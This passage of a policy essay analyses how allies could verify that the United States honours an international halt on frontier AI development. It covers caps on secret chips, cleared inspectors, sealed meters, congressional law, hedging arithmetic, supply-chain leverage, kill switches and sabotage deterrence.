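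A cap on the number of chips in secret facilities would at least limit how much AI development the United States could hide there. The United States would declare how many chips it kept in these facilities and let inspectors see all the others. Allies could check the declared number without entering the secret facilities, using the sampling method described earlier. If the United States declared 10,000 secret chips out of 14 million, a sample of 4,200 chips from the factories' records should include about three that it refused to show. If it refused to show twelve, the secret stock would probably be closer to 40,000.

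The cap is hard to set because a training run on even 10,000 H100s could exceed the MIRI ceiling in days. For a secret fleet to need a full year to exceed it, the cap would have to be about 80 H100s, which no large intelligence agency would accept. A cap large enough for agencies to accept would therefore stop only very large runs. The cap should also fall as algorithms improve.

Inspectors with security clearance could see much more, including the purpose of the work. They could tell their own governments only that the site complied, that it did not, or that they had not been shown enough to judge. Without the third option, an inspector might approve a site after seeing half of it. Washington would control the clearances and could remove an inspector who asked awkward questions. The most secret American programmes also limit access to people on a named list, and a cleared inspector who was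 not on the list would not know about the programme.

Sealed meters would use the sensors described earlier but send out only a pass or a fail, so no person would see any secrets. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea from 1996 to 2002 in the Trilateral Initiative. They built prototype instruments that could measure plutonium from weapons behind a barrier and show the inspector only a light. The instruments worked in demonstrations, but the three parties never put the system into use. AI meters are at an earlier stage, and a classified site would give a capable state its best opportunity to tamper with them in private.

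The most workable arrangement would probably be a low cap, with a meter on every chip it allowed and cleared inspectors who could go in when a meter failed or raised an alarm. Until the meters were ready, allies would have to rely on sealed slow cables and more frequent inspections. Small-scale research on algorithms would remain a risk.

### Would close intelligence partners see more?

The United States would almost certainly admit inspectors from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. As members of the intelligence partnership described earlier, these countries already have officials working inside one another's agencies and follow similar rules for vetting staff. Their inspectors could start much sooner than those from Germany, Japan or South Korea. Britain has a further advantage at laboratories such as Livermore, which hold nuclear weapon designs. American law protects these designs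 separately from other secrets, but the 1958 agreement that restored nuclear cooperation allows Britain to receive them.

Other allies might accept a British inspector's word, but they would have reason to be cautious, because the partners Washington trusts most also have the most to lose by accusing it. The arrangement would also recreate the unequal treatment that caused trouble in the 1960s, when Germans and Italians worried that France would gain an advantage and Japan insisted on terms as good as Euratom's.

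Mixed teams would be better. A German or Japanese inspector could take part in everything that did not require access to secrets, such as choosing serial numbers, checking seals and comparing chip counts, while a British or Australian colleague went into the most sensitive rooms. The whole team would have to agree on the report. The German or Japanese inspector, who would not have the same ties to Washington, would see whether the visible evidence supported the colleague's conclusion, although the colleague would still have a conflict of interest.

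### What could American law add?

The most important step in making the statute described earlier work at secret sites is to leave out a waiver like the one in the 1998 chemical law. If Congress insisted on a waiver, it could make each refusal to admit inspectors expire after a few weeks. It could also require the president to notify allies each time he used the waiver, so that they would at least know how often inspectors had been refused.

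Banning frontier AI development would be safer than only banning spending on it. In 1984 Congress prohibited intelligence agencies from spending money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. White House staff kept the rebels supplied with money from foreign governments and from secret arms sales to Iran until the scheme became public in 1986. Some officials argued that the restriction did not apply to the National Security Council. Companies could similarly let a secret AI project use their chips for free, so a spending limit should also cover donated computing and explicitly apply to every part of the executive branch.

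The rules on covert action would be of limited help, because they would probably not cover a team that secretly trained a model in Virginia. The law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. When an operation does meet that definition, the president must approve it in writing and normally inform the congressional intelligence committees before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances he can limit this notice to eight congressional leaders. His approval cannot authorise anything that breaks a statute, so a statutory ban on frontier development would also bind covert operations.

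Other reporting rules might apply. Intelligence agencies must keep the congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities, and the Pentagon must notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts a special access programme, its term for a project with extra secrecy. For the most sensitive programmes, it can limit the details to a few senior members. Congress could close the gaps by requiring a report on any training run or algorithm research above a stated size, whatever the agency called it. Allies could then rely much more on a written assurance from members of Congress that they knew of no forbidden work, because the law would have entitled those members to be told about it.

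The president's power to leave a treaty is the hardest thing to restrict. The Constitution explains how the United States joins a treaty but not how it withdraws, and presidents have usually acted alone. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002, and Trump withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. When members of Congress challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without settling who has the power. In December 2023, a new law barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it.

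Congress could write the same protection into the law on a halt. It should also make the domestic ban independent of the agreement, so that the ban stayed in force after a withdrawal until Congress repealed it. Allied inspectors would have to leave the classified sites, but anyone who then trained a forbidden model there would still be committing a crime. A president determined to go ahead might claim that the ban interfered with his powers as commander in chief, and the Justice Department, which would have to prosecute, answers to him.

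## What could allies do if they were still not convinced?

An ally could have inspectors in American data centres, backed by a strong American law, and still think there was a serious chance that the United States was cheating. It could accept that risk, put pressure on Washington, or prepare in case its suspicion was correct. How far it should go depends on how much it would lose if the United States were cheating.

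### What an ally stands to lose

If a secret American project built superintelligence and lost control of it, an ally would suffer along with everyone else, and its preparations at home would help little. If the Americans kept control, the ally would depend on a partner that had become far stronger by deceiving it.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, by researchers who want states to prevent superintelligence, describes a similar position in an open race. A country too weak to compete may join one superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls "Vassal's Wager". For this to succeed, the superpower must win the race, keep control of what it builds and avoid a devastating war with its rival. If each of these had an independent 70 percent chance, all three would happen only about 34 percent of the time. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the winner chose to ignore its sovereignty.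 A halt should spare allies this gamble, but if the United States secretly continued development, they would face it again without knowing.

The economic loss would probably build up slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment explained how a lead of a few months could grow. The leader designs a better product, tests it sooner, feeds the results back into its AI systems and starts the next design while others are still copying the first. Leicht does not expect this to be catastrophic in the near term, since foreigners could buy the better products too. He is more worried that other countries would gradually lose influence.

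The largest possible loss is political. Some strategists think advanced AI could give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could get its way against every other state indefinitely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are much less sure, because the leading state would have to reduce the harm from any retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a level it could accept. That would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. An ally should give this outcome some weight without treating it as the normal result of American cheating.

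Some allies might not see American cheating as a loss. If Japan or Taiwan suspected China of keeping a secret AI programme, it might be relieved to learn that the United States had one too. No allied government appears to have taken this position in public, and nobody seems to have defended it for a halt. The closest arguments are about an AI race, which Aschenbrenner wanted the United States and its allies to win. Tom Davidson, in *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, advises countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States against China and make sure it gives them access to frontier AI in return. Chatham House sees the case for siding with a superpower as strongest for states that face acute threats or already have close ties to one.

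An ally that applied this reasoning to a halt would be taking a large risk. China might discover the American reserve and leave the agreement, and the ally would then face the race it had joined the halt to avoid. The ally would also be trusting Washington to share a weapon that Washington had hidden from it. The preference makes most sense for a government that already thinks China is cheating, but that government would do better to ask for stronger inspections of China.

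### When would a hedge be worth its cost?

A hedge is anything an ally does to reduce its losses if the United States turns out to be cheating, such as keeping a research team together or storing chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hedge costs 1, American cheating would cost the ally 20, and the hedge would recover a quarter of that loss. If *p* is the chance of cheating, the ally's average losses are:

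without a hedge: 20*p*

with a hedge: 1 + 15*p*

The hedge is worthwhile when 5*p* is greater than 1, meaning the chance of cheating is above 20 percent. The two inspection outcomes worked out earlier fall on opposite sides of that threshold. An ally whose estimate had dropped to 10 percent would lose 2 on average without the hedge and 2.5 with it, so it should not hedge. At 26 percent, it would lose 5.2 without the hedge and 4.9 with it, so it should hedge. Better inspections could therefore change an ally's actions as well as its beliefs.

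An ally that starts with a 30 percent estimate that the United States is cheating would already be above the threshold for hedging on the day the halt begins. Inspections would take a year or more to reassure it. With the minimum package, assumed to have a 30 percent chance of detecting cheating each year, two clean years would lower the ally's estimate to about 17 percent. With the stronger package, at 50 percent a year, one clean year would lower it to about 18 percent. The ally should therefore begin with hedges it can cancel cheaply. Washington would have good reason to allow the most revealing inspections early, before allies spend money on hedges they would be reluctant to abandon.

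The result also depends heavily on how Washington reacts. If American officials took the hedge as a sign that the halt was failing, they might become more likely to cheat. If the hedge raised the chance of cheating by five percentage points, the ally's break-even estimate of that chance would rise from 20 to 35 percent, so an ally whose estimate was 26 percent should no longer hedge. An ally that partly welcomed an American reserve, and put its loss from American cheating at only 4, would gain nothing from this hedge even if it were certain that the United States was cheating.

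### Acting as a group

The easiest response is to demand more inspection, which allies would be more likely to get if they asked together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) recommends that middle powers, influential countries well short of superpower status, coordinate through their existing network of AI safety bodies. The article is about cyberattacks, but the same bodies could compare what their inspectors had seen in American data centres. The article also warns that siding with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis, and the events of June 2026 confirmed this within days.

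Some countries might get what they wanted by being useful to both sides. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which compares South Korea, Singapore and India, describes how technically capable states can gain influence by mediating between great powers that cannot verify each other's claims, and by certifying what each has done. In a halt led by Washington and Beijing, South Korea could offer inspectors whom both might accept. It would then see evidence that the MIRI draft would otherwise reserve for the United States and China.

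The researchers who described Vassal's Wager have also designed a treaty through which middle powers could put pressure on superpowers. It would come into force once its members had at least 20 percent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and stop buying AI services from them. A country that continued dangerous research would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would agree in advance on the penalty for each violation and impose it together, so that any retaliation fell on all of them. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the most dangerous research is as serious a threat as an armed attack.

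America's main allies could not bring this treaty into force by themselves. The European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand produce about 30 percent of the world's output but have only about 9 percent of its people. With India, they would pass both thresholds. But India has long avoided formal alliances, and the comparison with South Korea and Singapore suggests it would rather not commit itself.

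The treaty was also designed to stop a state that openly refuses to join a halt. A secret violation by a member is harder to punish, because allies could hardly begin an embargo over a 26 percent chance that the member was cheating. They could instead penalize things they can observe, such as a refused inspection, a chip missing without explanation or the expulsion of an inspector. Washington could then avoid the penalties by cooperating with inspectors, and allies would not have to prove that a secret project existed.

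### Withholding chips and the machines that make them

Allies have more power over chips than over any other part of AI, because Taiwan makes processors, South Korea makes memory and the Dutch firm ASML makes lithography machines. Leicht considers this supply chain the main leverage a group of middle powers would have, especially if Japan and South Korea joined the Dutch. Davidson would also use this leverage, though mainly to secure access to American models.

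An embargo would do very little to stop a secret project in the short term. It would reduce the number of new chips, but the United States already has at least 14 million H100-equivalents, and the project in the earlier example needed only 100,000. An embargo would put pressure on American companies that wanted new hardware to serve their customers, and they might lobby Washington to let the inspectors in. Threatening an embargo therefore has some value, and imposing one would not violate the halt.

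A Dutch ban on new chipmaking machines would also hurt the wrong countries first. ASML sells most of its best machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, both American partners, so the ban would affect them before it affected American data centres. The machines also depend on American technology, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate directly. Pausing deliveries of finished chips to the United States would target it more precisely, but Taiwan would have to do most of the pausing, and it relies on American help to defend against a Chinese invasion.

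### Building an allied model, turning to China or leaving

In June 2026, Leicht estimated that building their own frontier model would cost allies about $500 billion over four years, shared among the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan. That is $125 billion a year, or about a third of 1 percent of their combined output. Under his plan, governments would pay in all the money on the first day so that none could drop out later. The money would go to a new company run like an American laboratory, and each government would appoint one person to deal with the company.

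Getting the chips and software might be harder than raising the money. Leicht thinks the project would need around three million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each is roughly twice as powerful as an H100, from the previous generation, so together they would have at least six times the computing power the European Union had in the earlier comparison. The engineers would also want American AI coding tools, at least at first. Washington could refuse to provide either. Leicht would use the supply chain to bargain for them, and he thinks American officials might not take the project seriously enough to stop it early on.

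He does not expect it to happen. Britain, Japan and South Korea have good relations with Washington and would probably stay out at first. The cost would also rise by at least another $100 billion if governments took six months to agree. Davidson advises middle powers against trying to develop frontier AI because catching up would be so hard.

Training their own frontier model would also be illegal during a halt, and allies that did so would be doing what they suspected the United States of doing. They could legally keep a group of researchers working on permitted applications and own chips in monitored buildings, which would let them train a model sooner if the halt collapsed. The American reserve described earlier might begin in the same way, so allies should declare such a team and let others inspect it.

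A cheaper plan would be to stay a few months behind the leader and copy its advances. Leicht doubts that this would work even in an open race, because a follower needs to see what the leader is doing and, ideally, to train on its models' answers. The plan would fail against a secret project, because the allies would have no public model to copy and would not know how far behind they were.

Davidson argues that if the United States denied allies frontier AI, they should be willing to turn to China and even threaten to sell it chips and chipmaking machines instead. He concedes that this is far outside what most politicians would consider. It also suits a halt poorly, because China would have no new frontier models to offer if it had joined, and if it had stayed out, the allies would be supplying the one power still openly racing. If China was a member, the allies could take the milder step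 of sharing their evidence with Chinese inspectors and letting Beijing raise it on the council. Even that could do lasting damage to an alliance if it became known.

An ally could also leave. Under the MIRI draft, it would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters, so it would start its own programme with almost nothing. Scher and colleagues think that the United States and China together could bring any other developer into the agreement or suppress its work, using sanctions if necessary. The departing ally could therefore face penalties from the country it suspected of cheating. Giving notice might still serve as a warning, because the ally could withdraw the notice within the year if Washington opened more sites to inspection.

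### Which threats would Washington believe?

Leicht expects the United States to respond to an allied AI project by applying pressure in other areas, such as tariffs, intelligence sharing or support for Ukraine. He thinks no clever AI policy would prevent this, because the allies are weaker. Almost any threat an ally made during a halt would face the same problem. Washington knows that a government that needs American forces to deter an invasion will not risk losing them over a suspicion it cannot prove.

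| Response | Effect on a secret American project | Legal during a halt? | Who could credibly threaten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding more inspection | Might expose it | Yes | Almost any ally |
| Withholding new chips or machines | Little for several years | Probably | A group that included the main suppliers |
| Building a frontier model | None, though it could reduce the ally's losses | No | A large group, with difficulty |
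| Turning to China | None directly | Depends on what they traded | Very few |
| Leaving the halt | None | Yes, with notice | Allies that face no urgent military threat |

The responses Washington would fear most are therefore the ones it would least expect an ally to carry out. Smaller steps are more believable. An ally could say publicly that it could not confirm American compliance, or stop new American data centres from opening on its territory until inspectors had seen a particular site. Neither step would endanger its defence. A public statement of doubt could also hurt the United States a good deal if China was a member, because Beijing would quote it.

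Automatic penalties would help make larger threats credible. Suppose the agreement suspended chip deliveries to any member that refused an inspection for more than 30 days, unless the other members voted to continue them. A Japanese prime minister would then not have to decide to punish the country that protects Japan. Washington would have to persuade a majority of the other members to continue deliveries, whereas without the clause it might only have to persuade one or two nervous governments to do nothing. The United States would have to accept the clause when it joined, and allies could learn something about its intentions from whether it was willing to do so.

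Even nuclear-armed allies would gain little from their weapons. A British or French threat to use them over a suspicious data centre would not be credible, and Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles. Davidson, however, suggests that keeping a secure nuclear force would improve a middle power's bargaining position.

### Giving allies power over American chips

With better inspections, allies can see what the United States is doing. Other proposals would give them the power to stop it from developing frontier AI during a halt, or at least to penalize it for doing so.

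Davidson, who works at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI, proposes that middle powers eventually demand kill switches on American data centres. Under his proposed bargain, allies would supply chips and the United States would give them access to its models. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need the chips and could break the bargain, so allies would keep the power to destroy its data centres if it did. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a detailed proposal called Plan A in July 2026.

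According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Plan A calls on the United States, China and the other major powers to agree on a verified slowdown lasting perhaps a decade. The plan is looser than a halt because AI could keep improving under supervision. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that if the deal broke down, kill switches controlled by the rival could destroy the computing power added since the deal began. America's allies would not control those switches. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries are observers with almost no vote, but they receive data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander also reports the planners' estimate that about 1.5 percent of existing chips could stay hidden. For the American fleet of 14 million H100-equivalents, that would be 210,000, twice the size of the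 secret project in the earlier example.

A kill switch would do nothing about those chips, because nobody would have installed one on them. It would be far more useful if a president openly abandoned the halt and ordered the known data centres to start training. Inspectors would have to leave, but a switch that Washington could not quickly remove would give allies some time. It would therefore help with allies' doubt about how long an American promise will last, but not with their doubt about what the United States is doing in secret.

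The growing stock of chips could make such a withdrawal more dangerous every year. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 under Plan A and another 100-fold by 2040, so if the deal failed, AI could advance much faster than if there had never been a deal. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness because it lets chip factories keep producing. Allies could reduce this danger by asking for a limit on new chips, which would not require them to hold a switch.

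The switches would also create a risk of wrongful shutdowns. Suppose ten allies each held one, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of using it by mistake or losing control of it to hackers. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be almost 10 percent a year. If a shutdown required any three allies to act together, the chance would fall to about 0.01 percent, provided their mistakes were independent. They might not be, because one false intelligence report could mislead several governments at once. A switch that cut the power would be much safer than one that destroyed the chips, because the allies could restore power after a mistake.

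Allies might also hesitate to use a switch even if it worked perfectly, because their own hospitals, banks and armed forces would probably still run on American models during a halt, and shutting down the data centres would shut down those services too. A critical essay on Plan A, *AI 2040*, raises a related objection to the arrangement between Washington and Beijing, in which each side can destroy the other's computing power only if it is willing to lose its own.

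Keeping American chips on allied soil would be a less drastic guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. They proposed this to reassure adversaries that the United States would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival, and they consider it speculative and politically very unlikely for now.

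They also identify several weaknesses. An amount of hardware that seems large today could look trivial to a country that had built superintelligence, so losing it might not deter a government that expected to succeed. That government might also take the chips back by force. American intentions could also change after the promise, because new people took office or because the same people were tempted by power they had not had before. Allies face a further problem, since a host that relied on American troops might not dare to seize the chips.

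The idea is more attractive as a way of making inspection easier. An ally would control the entrance to a data centre on its own territory, so Washington could not turn away the ally's inspectors. The ally could also keep existing models running if Washington cut off access, provided the agreement gave it the right to a copy. Leicht favours a commercial version of this for ordinary times. A country would offer an American company a large data centre, ideally a gigawatt of capacity within two years, in return for the same access to the company's models that American customers have. The company would then have a reason to lobby against restrictions on that country.

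At the earlier figure of 100 MW for 100,000 H100-equivalents, a one-gigawatt site would hold about a million. Moving half of the American fleet would take seven such sites, and the seven million chips left behind would still be many times what a secret project needs. Washington would also worry that a host could seize the chips for its own frontier project, so the host would have to accept inspection too. Even so, a few sites abroad would give allies something valuable to hold and would do little harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

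### Would the threat of sabotage work better?

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will act to stop a rival without its permission. According to Oscar Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they expect great powers to attack a rival that is racing to superintelligence, perhaps first by hacking its data centres and, if necessary, by bombing them or their power supply. Fear of such attacks is supposed to deter any state from racing.

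MIRI's draft agreement includes a narrower version, which recognises a right, if other methods fail, to carry out limited cyber or military operations against a facility building superintelligence. Unlike with a kill switch, the target country has not agreed to the means of attack, and it could treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war.

America's allies could not credibly make this threat. A British or Japanese attack on an American data centre would destroy the alliance even if it killed no one, and most allied governments would consider that worse than the project they were trying to stop. China could make the threat more believably. An ally might therefore benefit if fear of China kept the United States from breaking the halt, but if China attacked, the ally could be drawn into the war on the American side. Experts disagree widely about how likely such attacks are, and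 Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end.

Sabotage also works only against a project that the attacker can find. The threat of it might deter someone from building a large new data centre, which satellites would probably reveal anyway, but not a team with a thousand chips in an ordinary office building. An attacker could also mistake permitted work at a known data centre for a violation. The threat could make inspections less reliable, because an American government that feared a strike on its declared sites would have an honest reason to scatter its chips and keep some locations secret. If allies want a complete inventory, they should ask for rules that protect declared sites from attack as long as inspectors can enter them.
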